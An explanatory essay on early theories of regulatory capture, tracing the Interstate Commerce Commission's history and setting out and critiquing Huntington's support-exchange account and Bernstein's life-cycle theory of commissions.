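# Early theories of regulatory capture: Huntington, Bernstein and Kolko

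## Railroad regulation and the independent commission

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator systematically serves the industry it regulates at the expense of the wider public. Three American scholars explained how public agencies come to serve private industries before the idea had this name. They wrote before the economist George Stigler published his theory of regulation in 1971, where accounts of capture often begin. All three wrote about the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads.

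In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, Samuel Huntington (1952) argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission declined because it gave the railroads favourable decisions in exchange for their political support.

Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, examined the federal commissions as a group in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He argued that a commission loses its vigour in stages and ends up protecting the industry it was meant to control.

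Gabriel Kolko was a New Left historian, part of a radical movement of the 1960s that distrusted both big business and liberal reform. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), he argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start.

### Why railroads came first

A railroad spends much of its money before the first train runs. Track, bridges and stations cost about the same whether two trains a day use them or ten, and even most running expenses can't be assigned to any one carload. The economist Frank Taussig explained the effect on prices in 1891, and a 2015 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* restates his argument with approval. Where lines compete, each gains by taking any load that pays more than the small expense it directly adds. A roadbed can't be moved or put to another use, so the weaker lines keep competing, and rates fall far below what a railroad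 needs to cover its total costs. Railroads must then recover the rest from customers who have no other way to ship.

Suppose a railroad carries 1,000 carloads a year, 500 between two big cities that other lines also serve and 500 from farm towns along the way, where it has no competitors. Each carload adds $10 in direct expense, and track and debt cost $40,000 a year however much the railroad carries. Competition holds the city rate to $16 a carload, so the city traffic contributes only $3,000 toward the $40,000. The farm towns must cover the other $37,000, which raises their rate to $84 a carload. The city traffic still lowers the towns' rate, even though charging them $84 for a shorter trip looks like extortion. Without that traffic, the towns would have to cover the full $40,000 and pay $90 a carload.

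Taussig concluded that unequal rates followed from the railroads' costs, and he pointed out that government-run railways charged them too. His argument is sound but limited. A high local rate does not prove monopoly profit, which can be established only by comparing the railroad's total revenue with its total costs. But his reasoning does not guarantee that a real railroad would stop at $84, and a line alone in its territory had no competitor to keep it from charging more. In 1905 the Dartmouth economist Frank Dixon raised a different objection, that rates that ignored distance caused freight to travel by roundabout routes and goods of the same kind to pass one another on the way to distant markets, at the country's expense.

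Shippers saw only the rates they paid, which were sometimes higher for shorter trips. *Wabash v. Illinois*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1886, involved two shipments to New York from towns in Illinois. The railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer to New York.

Rebates were the other great grievance. A rebate was a partial refund, often secret, that gave a favoured shipper a lower rate than the published one. A big shipper could threaten to move its freight to a rival line, and a railroad with trains to fill would usually refund part of the charge to keep the business. Farmers shipped too little to make such threats, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. The railroads tried to end the rate wars with pools, agreements to divide traffic or revenue so that no member gained by cutting rates,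 but the pools kept breaking down.

The states regulated railroads before Congress did. In the 1870s, legislatures influenced by the Grangers, a farmers' movement, passed laws to control railroad rates, and the Supreme Court upheld such controls in 1877. In *Wabash*, the Court then struck down the Illinois law against charging more for short hauls than for long ones, ruling that only Congress could regulate commerce between states. This left most long-distance traffic unregulated. By then Congress had been debating railroad regulation for nearly twenty years, over more than 150 bills, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. A Senate committee under Shelby Cullom had recommended a national commission in January 1886, and Congress created one a year later.

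### The statutes

Eight acts matter for what follows.

- 1887, Act to Regulate Commerce: created the ICC, required "reasonable and just" rates and their publication, and banned rebates, pools and higher charges for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line.
- 1903, Elkins Act: made any departure from the published rate an offence, and punished the shipper who took a rebate as well as the railroad that gave it.
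- 1906, Hepburn Act: let the ICC set maximum rates for the future, enlarged its membership, and brought oil pipelines, express companies and sleeping-car companies under it.
- 1910, Mann-Elkins Act: let the ICC suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, put the burden of justifying the increase on the railroad, and tightened the rule on short and long hauls.
- 1920, Transportation Act: told the ICC to set rates that would earn the railroads as a whole a fair return on the value of their property, gave it power over minimum rates, new lines and abandonments, and allowed pools with its approval.
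- 1935, Motor Carrier Act: put interstate trucking and bus companies under the ICC, including their entry into the business.
- 1940, Transportation Act: added barges and other domestic shipping, and directed the ICC to preserve the "inherent advantages" of each kind of transport.
- 1948, Reed-Bulwinkle Act: exempted carriers' joint rate-making from the antitrust laws where the ICC had approved the agreement. Congress passed it over President Truman's veto.

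The ICC of 1887 was much weaker than it appears in the first entry. It could find a rate unjust and order the railroad to stop charging it, but if the railroad refused, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set a new rate to replace the old one. That same year the Court let railroads use competition on the through route to justify a higher local charge, which made the rule on short hauls largely ineffective. Hugo Meyer, a Chicago economist who defended the railroads' pricing, counted 35 disputes over the commission's rate orders that had reached the federal courts by 1905, of which the railroads had won 32.

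The purpose of these laws also changed. Up to 1910, Congress mostly gave the ICC powers to restrain the railroads. In 1920 it made the commission responsible for the railroads' earnings and permitted, under supervision, the pools it had banned in 1887. By 1940 the commission was also regulating the truckers and barge lines that competed with the railroads for freight.

### What made a commission independent

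An independent regulatory commission is a multi-member federal agency outside the executive departments and partly protected from presidential control. The 1887 act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) set the pattern. It provided for five commissioners with staggered six-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. Nobody who worked for a railroad or owned its stock or bonds could serve. The President appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent but could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The commission had less independence at first, because the Secretary of the Interior had to approve its staff and expenses until Congress ended that requirement in 1889.

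Expertise was one of two things reformers expected from this design. Railroads charged an enormous number of separate rates, and a commissioner who stayed for years, with a permanent staff, could learn the business as no legislator or judge would. Balthasar Meyer, a Wisconsin economist and state railroad commissioner who later joined the ICC, argued in 1905 that competition had failed to control rates in every country with railways, and that a commission was better suited than a court to settle disputes between hostile interests. Hugo Meyer answered that the ICC had no consistent principle for setting rates and was behaving like a "deputy Congress".

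Independence was also meant to keep commissioners impartial. A commissioner decides disputes between a railroad and its customers, much as a judge does, and would struggle to be impartial if the President could fire him for an unwelcome decision. Supporters of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition, also wanted policy to stay steady from one President to the next.

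Formal independence did not guarantee either quality. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in his concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), described William Humphrey, a former congressman who joined the FTC in 1925. Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been party loyalty and perhaps close ties to northwestern lumber companies, which had recently suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. One appointment proves little about commissions in general, but it does show that a bar on arbitrary removal does not control who is appointed. The ICC, however, was highly regarded for most of its life, and even Huntington, before describing its decay, credited it with "an enviable reputation for honesty, impartiality, and expertise".

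### The attack of 1937 and the ruling of 2026

Humphrey also gave his name to the case that protected commissioners from dismissal at will for ninety years. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal at the FTC and dismissed him in 1933 without alleging any of the causes in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the President. An earlier decision had allowed presidents to dismiss executive officers at will, but the justices held that the FTC did not exercise executive power. Its work was "quasi-legislative" when it filled in the details of a law and "quasi-judicial" when it decided cases, so Congress could limit the grounds for removing its members.

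Two years later Roosevelt's Committee on Administrative Management, under Louis Brownlow, attacked the independent commissions. Its report, in Teaching American History's *Excerpts from the President's Committee on Administrative Management*, counts more than a dozen of them and calls them a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. Voters held the President responsible for how the government ran, yet he could not direct the commissions, and Congress had found no effective way to supervise them. The committee also complained that the commissions were unfair to the people who appeared before them, because the same commissioners acted as prosecutor and judge. It added that commissioners both made policy and decided cases, and that lobbying that is proper in the first role is improper in the second.

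The committee's proposed remedy was to move each commission into an executive department and split it into two sections. An administrative section, under a chief who answered to the department's secretary and so to the President, would write rules, investigate complaints and prepare cases. A judicial section, whose members would keep their protection from removal, would decide the cases. The committee thought the change would be modest, because commissioners already spent most of their time deciding cases that their staffs had prepared. Congress defeated the first reorganization bill in 1938, which Dearborn (2018), in *Foundations of the Modern Presidency*, interprets as a deliberate refusal to give the President control of the commissions.

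The committee accepted that the commissions had been honest and competent, but said this was not enough because nobody could hold them to that standard. It did not accuse them of serving industry. Fifteen years later, Huntington and Bernstein asked where an agency without the President's backing finds political support.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case began after President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging neglect or misconduct, and Slaughter sued. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases under them and sues to enforce them, and that the President must be free to dismiss the people who wield this power because the Constitution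 gives all of it to him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the text of the Constitution contains no such rule and that Congresses and presidents had been creating commissions of this kind since the ICC.

The ruling covers only the FTC. But dozens of other agencies have similar statutory protections, and the Congressional Research Service judged in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the President can now probably remove their members at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of its governors because of the central bank's distinct history. Neither decision affected the ICC, which Congress had abolished at the end of 1995.

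The central issue in the case was the separation of powers, and the justices did not have to decide whether independent commissioners favour the industries they regulate. Roberts remarked that officials who escape the President's oversight often become more subservient to Congress. Gorsuch cited Bernstein's book for the point that Congress might never have passed many regulatory laws if it could not have given the work to agencies somewhat independent of the President.

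### The public interest account

The case for commissions rested on what scholars now call the public interest account of regulation, which holds that regulation is created to protect the public from market abuses and mostly does so. In roughly this account's version of railroad history, companies with local monopolies overcharged farmers and small merchants, who organized first in the states and then nationally. Congress responded by creating a commission of neutral experts. When the commission proved too weak, the account continues, the same public pressure produced stronger laws, and rates became fairer.

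The National Archives attributes the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 largely to decades of public demand, and notes that both major parties and pressure groups from every region supported it. Huntington also credited farmers and commercial shippers with that law and the Hepburn Act, and named the railroads and the courts as the chief opponents of the Interstate Commerce Commission in its first two decades.

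The account combines two claims, one about why regulation begins and one about what it does afterwards. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second, because a law that farmers won can later end up protecting the railroads. Huntington and Bernstein accepted much of the claim about origins but rejected the claim about results. Kolko rejected both.

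## How an agency trades decisions for political support

Samuel Huntington was an instructor in government at Harvard when he published his article on the ICC in April 1952. He wanted to explain why such a well-regarded commission was losing influence. Its staff was shrinking, the Supreme Court was reversing it more often, and since 1950 a new Undersecretary of Commerce had been taking over leadership of federal transport policy. Huntington blamed the decline on the commission's dependence on the railroads.

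Huntington argued that to survive, an agency needs more political support than opposition. Congress can cut its money, narrow its powers, place it under another agency or abolish it, and somebody usually wants one of these to happen. Support can come from the President, members of Congress, other agencies, interest groups or the general public. Huntington called an agency's ability to keep this surplus of support its viability. Groups gain and lose power over time, so an agency that doesn't replace weakening supporters will have less support relative to its opposition. He called this condition marasmus, a medical word for wasting away.

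Huntington took the general theory from other political scientists. Pendleton Herring had written in 1936 that regulators depend on the cooperation of the firms they regulate. In 1949 Norton Long argued that American parties give administrators too little power, so agencies have to gather it from the groups they serve. Huntington also cited David Truman's 1951 book on interest groups and a 1950 textbook by Herbert Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson. His own contribution was to follow one agency through a change of supporters and work out what it gave up in return for the new ones' support.

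### From farmers to railroads

Until the First World War the commission relied on the farmers and shippers who had campaigned for it. After 1918 that coalition weakened, partly because the commission had stopped the worst discrimination, which left shippers with less reason to be politically active. Farmers lost influence as people moved to the cities, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little interest in restraining business. The railroads had decided that they could accept regulation, so the commission turned to them for political support. Huntington called this an affiliation, a lasting exchange of support and favourable decisions between an agency and one interest group.

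Huntington documented the railroads' side of the exchange from congressional hearings and the trade press. The railroads praised the commission lavishly, fought plans to put it under the President's control, and objected when other departments intervened in its cases. They also campaigned to extend its authority. When Congress was considering trucking regulation, the commission admitted in 1932 that shippers had hardly asked for it and that the demand came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates for trucks. The commission supported regulation even though most truckers and all the main farm organizations opposed it, and got control of trucking in 1935 and of barges in 1940. By 1950 the Association of American Railroads wanted the commission to run every federal transport programme, including road building.

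Huntington's favourite proof that this support mattered was a Senate vote of 1950. President Truman had proposed nearly identical plans for six commissions, each giving more authority to a chairman whom the President would choose. The Senate needed 49 votes to block a plan. Senators tried to block four of the six. The committee that held hearings heard mostly railroad witnesses on the ICC's plan, and this was the only plan it recommended blocking. The Senate blocked it by 66 votes to 13. Huntington concluded that the railroads had saved the ICC from a fate "to which five other commissions succumbed".

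One of his own footnotes contradicts this. On the same day, the Senate also blocked the plan for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) by 50 votes to 23, against the committee's advice. So the plans went through for four commissions, and one of the two that escaped had nothing to do with railroads. The committee's exception for the ICC and the larger vote to protect it do suggest that the railroads had influence, and eleven senators voted to protect the ICC but not the FCC. Still, many senators evidently disliked such plans, whoever was lobbying against them.

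### What the railroads received

The contrast between early and later rate decisions is central to the article. In a general rate case, railroads asked the ICC to raise rates across a region or the whole country. They first did so in 1911, and the commission refused. Through 1917 it refused further requests or granted only a small part of them, even though wholesale prices had been soaring since 1916. The railroads got substantial relief only in March 1918.

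The commission then allowed a large increase in 1920, cut rates by ten per cent in 1922, and in 1926 refused a general increase outright for the last time. During the Depression it granted "emergency" increases while other prices collapsed, and in 1933 it rejected the shippers' petition for a reduction. Between June 1946 and September 1951 it approved ten general increases, which together raised basic freight rates by 67.6 per cent.

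Huntington compared freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913.

| Year | Freight rates | Wholesale prices | Rates relative to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–29 | about 165 | about 140 | 18% above |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 | 15% above |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 | 4% above |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 | 1% below |

He labelled the space between the two lines on his graph "the price of railroad support". In 1945 freight cost about 15 per cent more, relative to other goods, than it had in 1913. By 1950 that premium had gone, because prices had risen 53 per cent in five years and freight rates only 32 per cent. If the gap measures favouritism, the favouritism disappeared while the commission was approving repeated rate increases.

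Huntington answered that regulated prices normally lag far behind during inflation, so a commission that kept rates anywhere near prices must have been trying hard to help the railroads. That is reasonable, but the same lag would keep regulated rates up when prices fall, so it must explain part of the gap between rates and prices that opened in the 1930s. It can't explain the emergency rate increases, which were deliberate. But a railroad with heavy fixed costs does need more money from each carload when it has fewer of them.

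His evidence on trucks depends less on averages. From 1937 to 1940, truckers had to justify cutting a rate to compete, but railroads did not. The commission kept treating them differently for two years after Congress brought the truckers' rule into line with the railroads' in 1938. It also often applied different tests of cost. Suppose a load adds $10 to a carrier's expenses and its share of overheads is $4. A railroad could bid $11, because the commission let it count only the added expense, but a trucker with the same costs had to charge $14. In 1940 the commission let the southern railroads lower their charges on about 3,500 commodities without suspending the cuts for investigation.

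The barge lines had similar complaints. Between 1930 and 1934 the railroads filed 136 requests to charge less for a longer haul than for a shorter one to compete with shipping. By April 1935 the commission had granted 88 and denied 19. It also let railroads charge more for carrying grain east from Chicago if the grain had arrived by barge, until the Supreme Court stopped this in 1947. Coastal shipping fell from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 ten years later. The war had suspended the service, and Huntington blamed the commission only in part for the decline.

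The commission was also reluctant to help enforce the antitrust laws against railroads. In 1932 the main western lines signed an agreement on settling disputes over rates. Members of the commission knew about it for eleven years but did not require the railroads to file it, although the law provided for this. The Justice Department learned of it only in 1943 and asked for a copy on April 9. The railroads supplied one on April 14, filed another with the commission the same day, and cancelled the agreement nine days later.

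### A patron in decline

These decisions made enemies of the truckers, the barge lines and most farm groups. The Department of Agriculture opposed rate increases on the farmers' behalf, and the Justice Department and the wartime price controllers also fought the commission. Congress had ordered it in 1940 to treat all forms of transport impartially, and members complained that it was not doing so. By Huntington's count, the commission won 93 per cent of its Supreme Court cases in 1936–40, 82 per cent in 1941–45 and 74 per cent in 1946–50.

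The railroads' support might have outweighed all this while they dominated transport, but they were losing traffic to trucks, barges and aircraft, and their political influence was shrinking too. The commission had successfully changed supporters after 1918 but was failing to do so again. Huntington's explanation for this is thin. If agencies seek support, the ICC should have courted the growing trucking industry. Its Bureau of Motor Carriers did, and got on so well with the truckers that the railroads complained. But the commissioners took duties away from the bureau, which is hard to reconcile with an agency trying to survive, unless an old affiliation is very difficult to leave.

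Huntington proposed to abolish the ICC as an independent agency. He reasoned that a commission that depends on a single industry is no longer impartial and so has lost its claim to independence. He wanted separate commissions for railroads, highways and waterways inside the Department of Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce would set general policy for all three and take over the ICC's executive work. In a later defence of the plan, he added that the Secretary should not be able to dismiss commissioners or dictate the result of a case.

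### The exchange with Morgan and Williams

Charles Morgan and Dickerman Williams criticized Huntington's argument in the *Yale Law Journal*. Morgan was the chief carrier research analyst on the ICC's staff but wrote in a personal capacity, and Williams had been general counsel of the Department of Commerce. In November 1953 the journal published Huntington's answer to both critics, in *The ICC Re-Examined*, along with their responses to him.

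Huntington accused Morgan of defending the commission's decisions when the question was only who had gained from them. Morgan thought that who gained could not be separated from whether the decisions were justified. If a railroad needs a higher rate to keep up an adequate service, he argued, refusing it does not help shippers, and granting it does not favour the railroad at their expense. He added that commissioners were applying the law. The act of 1920 emphasized adequate railroad earnings, and the tracks and equipment were worn out by then, so that year's rate increase needed no political explanation.

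Morgan listed railroad disputes with the commission over trucking licences, bankruptcies, trainload rates and many other matters, and thought the railroads disagreed with it at least as often as other carriers did. Huntington called these disputes exceptions. Morgan also said that the railroads had defended the commission only to protect themselves. This does little to weaken Huntington's argument, since trading decisions for political support doesn't require either side to care about the other.

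Morgan's criticism of the rate index was more damaging. The index measured what railroads earned on average, so it could change with the mix of freight. If a railroad carries equal amounts of coal at one cent and machinery at three, it averages two cents. If machinery grows to three-quarters of the traffic, the average rises to two and a half, though no shipper is paying a higher rate. Huntington conceded that this criticism was "quite valid", but maintained that the index was the best available and good enough to show a change of policy after 1920. He also cited a better index, kept by the ICC since 1947, which showed that freight rates had risen 25 per cent by 1950, while wholesale prices had risen 18.6 per cent. Prices had evidently risen faster than freight rates just after the war, and the commission then let the railroads catch up.

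Huntington and Morgan also disagreed about the antitrust exemptions. Huntington said the commission had approved all the major rate-making agreements submitted under the 1948 act. Morgan counted 29 decisions by June 1953. Only six approved an agreement as submitted, but another 16 approved one with conditions, so most of the carriers got an exemption.

Huntington now cited the budget as evidence of decline. The commission's money for general expenses had fallen from $7.9 million in 1940 to $6.6 million in 1953, and its staff from about 2,440 to 1,634. Morgan replied that Congress was economizing everywhere. He compared the ICC with five other regulators from 1946 to 1954 and found that Congress had cut the ICC's initial request by more than the others' in only one of the nine years. This is a good answer, because a loss of support peculiar to the ICC should have left it worse off than the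 other regulators. Morgan also reported that the commission had won 89 and 81 per cent of the cases in its last two annual reports. He warned against reading much into either set of percentages, since defeats can easily cluster.

Williams concentrated on the remedy. He agreed that an agency inside a Cabinet department would need the railroads' protection less, but he asked why the department would resist their influence any better. The Department of Commerce was close to business and already promoted aviation and shipping, so it might well come to feel responsible for promoting railroads too. In May 1953 the *Washington Post* had reported that the Secretary of Commerce favoured a bill to speed up railroad rate increases and that the ICC opposed it. Williams pointed out that, by Huntington's own theory, the department must now be more dependent on the railroads than the commission was. He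 also doubted that a Secretary who issued policy directives could be kept from controlling individual cases.

Huntington argued for the move on the same grounds as the Brownlow committee in 1937, that independent commissions answer to nobody. This argument leaves Williams's question open, because a President who needs the railroads' support could favour them too.

### Do favourable decisions prove an exchange?

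Huntington showed that the commission leaned towards the railroads. Morgan could explain the stricter rules for truckers as a way to stop them from ruining one another with price cuts, but neither costs nor the law explains why the commission left the western agreement unfiled for eleven years.

Claiming that the commissioners traded decisions for support is stronger than claiming that they were biased, because it means they would have decided differently if they had not needed the railroads' support. Huntington produced no letter, minute or testimony in which a commissioner reasoned this way. He relied mainly on the fact that the decisions changed when the supporters changed. But Congress rewrote the law at the same time, in 1920, so the timing fits Morgan's explanation equally well. The decisions could also have led to the support. Commissioners who had spent their careers on railroad problems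 might have favoured railroads out of habit or conviction, and the railroads would have praised and defended them for it.

The trade Huntington described was a tendency in the commission's general policy, which no commissioner had to agree to or even notice. He did not suspect corruption, and in the 1953 exchange he wrote that there had "never been anything remotely resembling improper influence or scandal" in the commission's specific cases. Such a tendency is more plausible than a conspiracy but much harder to test.

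### The forecast

Huntington predicted that if the commission kept favouring the railroads, it would eventually become unviable, and agencies better able to serve the public interest would replace it.

When Congress created a Department of Transportation in 1966, fourteen years after Huntington had diagnosed the ICC's decline, it could have done roughly what he had proposed. President Johnson's administration considered merging the ICC with the airline and shipping regulators but dropped the idea early, according to the US Department of Transportation. The new department took over the ICC's safety work. The Senate Government Operations Committee's *Establishing a Department of Transportation* (1966) explained that the commission kept its economic regulation, which included control of rates.

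By then the ICC had also changed sides in at least one important dispute. In 1963 two railroads cut their joint rate for carrying ingot moulds to Kentucky from $11.86 a ton to $5.11, to match what shippers were paying to send them by barge and truck. The ICC, the truckers and the barge operators all appealed to the Supreme Court against the railroads. This is the reverse of the alignment Huntington described, although one case can't establish a general change.

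The truckers' attitude changed even more. They had mostly opposed regulation before 1935, and after the war they had considered trying to escape the ICC. But in 1980 the American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters union strongly opposed Congress's plan to deregulate trucking, according to Econlib, an economics website. Regulation had kept out new competitors and let trucking companies set rates together, and established firms wanted to keep both advantages. This supports Huntington's general idea that an industry will defend a regulator that protects it. But he had expected the truckers' hostility to help bring the commission down, and Morgan's 1953 view that they had no serious wish to weaken it was more accurate.

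The commission's own behaviour is harder to fit into the theory. President Ford appointed several commissioners who favoured competition, President Carter appointed more, and they began loosening control of trucking before Congress acted. The 1980 law left them room to preserve much of the old system, but they went well beyond what it required, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*, which argued that they should go further still. An agency trying to keep its powers and supporters would hardly have done this. Huntington had listed the President among an agency's possible supporters, so he could have argued that the commission had found a new one. But the President wanted the commission to do less, and serving him did not help it survive.

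Congress abolished the ICC in 1995, forty-three years after Huntington's article. He had expected other agencies to take over its work and regulate more fairly. But by then Congress and the commission had ended much of the regulation, and a small successor, the Surface Transportation Board, took on what remained for the railroads.

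## How a commission loses its vigour in stages

Huntington described how one commission came to depend on one industry. Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, looked for a pattern common to all commissions and divided a commission's history into gestation, youth, maturity and old age.

### The four stages

Zellner (1974), in *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions*, summarized this life cycle before testing it. Gestation begins when organized groups press for a law against some abuse and ends when they get one. The law usually says little about what the commission should do, so the first commissioners must work that out themselves. They don't know whether the courts will uphold their decisions, and they protect themselves by adopting strict, court-like procedures.

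A young commission has what Bernstein called "an aggressive, crusading spirit". The public is still watching, and the commissioners want its respect. They open cases on their own initiative and experiment with new methods. Bernstein expected this vigorous period to be brief.

Maturity begins as people forget why they wanted a commission. The commissioners now struggle to keep their funding without the industry's help, and find it even harder to get new powers. They spend their energy defending the budget before legislators, and the rest of their work becomes routine.

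By old age the commission mainly preserves the industry as it stands. Cases pile up, and budget cuts prevent the commissioners from hiring the staff to clear them. Bernstein set no length for this stage. It may end when the legislature replaces the commission with a new agency, but more often the legislature gives the old one new duties, with more money and perhaps a new division to carry them out. The commission then recovers some of its vigour and begins to age again.

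### Separating the causes

Bernstein combined several causes of decline, and not all of them depend on a commission's age. Public attention fades as a commission ages, since people rarely stay angry about railroad rates for decades. Political backing tends to fade with it, but a president can also neglect a commission that is still popular. Bernstein wrote in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that modern presidents had given little priority to choosing commissioners and had seldom looked for people who would strengthen the commissions. He quoted James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who had made the same complaint about the previous ten years.

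Court-like procedure is a problem from the beginning. A commission that makes policy by deciding cases has to wait for suitable cases to arrive, and the interests at stake may clash so sharply that the decision produces only a vague policy, or none. If the commissioners set a precise rule, it may fit very few later cases. Relying on precedent adds a problem that grows as the commission ages, because the industry changes while the old decisions remain in effect.

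Firms appear before the commission constantly, and the public hardly ever does. Zellner pointed out that firms can testify in favour of a commission's budget or oppose the reappointment of a commissioner who has given them trouble, which is close to the exchange of favours that Huntington described at the ICC. But any agency that regulates an industry has to deal with it every day, including one inside an executive department.

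Close contact with industry isn't always harmful. In his 1961 article, Bernstein discussed the National Institutes of Health, which then licensed vaccines, and the SEC's programme for registering new securities. Both agencies worked closely with the firms they regulated, and he thought this had probably given them a clearer idea of what the public needed. Vaccine manufacturers share the public's interest in safe vaccines, whereas a railroad asking for a higher rate has no such interest in common with the shipper who will pay it.

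### Independence and political leadership

Bernstein thought that shielding commissioners from party politics also deprived them of the political support they needed to resist the industry they regulated. A president who has taken responsibility for a regulatory programme has some reason to defend it when powerful firms object. Commissioners whom the president ignores must look elsewhere for support, and usually only the industry is still interested.

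Bernstein also doubted that independence attracted better people, and suggested that commissioners had, if anything, tended to be of lower quality than other agency heads. He criticized the habit of treating regulation as a technical job that experts could do apart from the rest of government. The ICC's trucking decisions, for example, affected farmers and overlapped with the work of the Department of Agriculture.

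Bernstein's remedy was to give regulators political leadership instead of protecting them from it. The Brownlow committee had wanted this too, but Bernstein doubted its plan to separate policymaking from deciding cases. He argued that regulators often can't settle a policy until they see what is at stake in a real case, and that nobody had shown they would plan better without the power to decide cases.

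By 1961 Bernstein had a longer list of conditions that he thought would make regulation more effective. Regulators should rely less on coercion and give firms some incentive to comply. The law should have goals that people understand and accept. Some competition should survive in the industry, and no single licence should be so valuable that firms will do almost anything to get it. He was thinking of television, where rival applicants fought over licences worth millions of dollars. He offered the list as a hypothesis for others to test.

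Louis Jaffe, a professor of administrative law at Harvard, reviewed Bernstein's book for the *Yale Law Journal* in 1956 and disliked the tendency to blame the agencies. He called them a scapegoat in *Bureaucracy Defended*, a letter to Harvard's student newspaper about another attack on them. If anybody was at fault, he wrote, it was the legislature, which was indecisive because the public could not agree on what it wanted. This is a serious difficulty for Bernstein's remedy, because a president can support a commission but can't give it a clear purpose if Congress and the voters disagree about what that purpose should be. Bernstein's own account of gestation, in which legislators pass a vague law and leave the commissioners to interpret it, suggests that some of the trouble starts before the commission exists.

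### Bernstein's doubts about the evidence

Six years after his book appeared, Bernstein complained that scholars had done remarkably little empirical work on regulation. They had freely asserted that industries capture their regulators but rarely published detailed studies of how an industry influenced a particular agency. He thought the claim had gained acceptance "partly by repetition" and partly from what political scientists were writing about American politics in general.

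He was by then directing a comparison of seven regulatory programmes, run by independent commissions, executive departments and a government corporation. His preliminary view was that commissions probably differed more than they resembled one another. The SEC's registration programme had been politically stable for at least twenty years, while the ICC was in dispute with the farm bloc in Congress. A stable programme may still be in decline, so this contrast doesn't disprove the life cycle. But if an agency's history depends mostly on its industry and the goals Congress gives it, there is less reason to expect all commissions to pass through the same stages.

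### A commission in Virginia

The State Corporation Commission of Virginia, whose history Zellner studied from its creation, began much as Bernstein would have expected. Bills for a railroad commission failed twice in the early 1870s. In 1877 the legislature created one, but it could only supervise the railroads and make recommendations. Reformers tried three times to strengthen it, and the railroads defeated them each time. Virginia got a strong commission from a constitutional convention in 1901–02, about thirty years after the first bill.

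The convention's main purpose, however, was to restrict voting, especially by Black Virginians. The campaign for railroad regulation had done little since 1892. So the commission did not arrive at the peak of a growing protest, contrary to what Bernstein's account of gestation would suggest, although it had wide public support when it opened in 1903.

Judging by its budget, the commission had a long youth. It received a steady one per cent or so of the state budget until 1927. Voters elected the commissioners from 1919 to 1926, which Zellner thought might have kept people interested in their work. The governor and then the legislature later chose them, and by the 1960s the commission's share had fallen to about a quarter of one per cent. Although this decline resembles Bernstein's maturity and old age, the commission's own budget had increased about twentyfold by 1972–73, even after allowing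 for inflation. Its share fell because the rest of the state government was growing much faster.

The legislature also kept giving the commission new duties. The commission had gained some in most of the years when its share of the budget rose, which fits Bernstein's idea that new duties can help an ageing commission recover.

Zellner then tested the life cycle statistically, using 34 observations of the commission's budget between 1905 and 1971. He estimated how the budget varied with the commission's age, the security of the commissioners' jobs, the number of their duties, the state's total appropriations and the value of the firms they regulated. Zellner reasoned that if Bernstein was right, the budget should lose momentum as the commission aged and its members' jobs became more secure, and should rise when the commission took on new duties. The value of the regulated firms should also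 matter more than the state's total appropriations, since a vigorous commission would get money according to its workload.

The results did not support this. When state appropriations were ten per cent higher, the commission's budget was nearly six per cent higher, and when there was ten per cent more regulated property, it was about three and a half per cent higher. The difference between these two effects was too small to be statistically reliable. Age, job security and new duties had no detectable effect. The budget was also no higher in the years when voters elected the commissioners, which counts against the view that public attention keeps a commission well funded.

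Zellner rejected the life cycle on these results, but his test was unlikely to detect one. The curve he used for the effect of age rises quickly and then levels off, so it could not have shown a commission growing in its youth and shrinking in old age. A budget is also a poor measure of vigour. Bernstein thought that a mature commission gets money with the industry's help, so a thoroughly captured commission might be well funded. Zellner acknowledged that a large and growing budget doesn't prove that a commission is doing a good job.

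### Does the metaphor explain anything?

Posner (2014) pointed out in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* that calling the stages youth and old age makes a commission's decline sound like an internal process, although Bernstein was describing an industry taking control of its regulator.

Forty years earlier, in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) had made a more damaging criticism of Bernstein, Huntington and other political scientists. He said they had a hypothesis but no theory to support it. They had not explained why only the industry could capture a commission, when the industry's customers also care about the rates the commission sets. Nor had they explained why an industry strong enough to take over a commission could not stop the legislature from creating one. He also thought that regulators and firms bargain with each other, and that it was misleading to describe their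 relationship as conquest.

Some of this can be answered. An industry may lose to an angry public and later win, without having grown any stronger, because the public has lost interest. Huntington had also described an exchange, which is a kind of bargain.

Posner's evidence is harder for the life-cycle theory to explain. The theory doesn't predict whether the ICC would favour railroads, truckers or barge lines, or which of the competing telephone and telegraph companies the FCC would favour. Posner also noted that regulators often help an industry's customers. He thought the ICC's history contradicted the theory too, because the Hepburn Act strengthened the commission nineteen years after its creation, when it should have been losing vigour.

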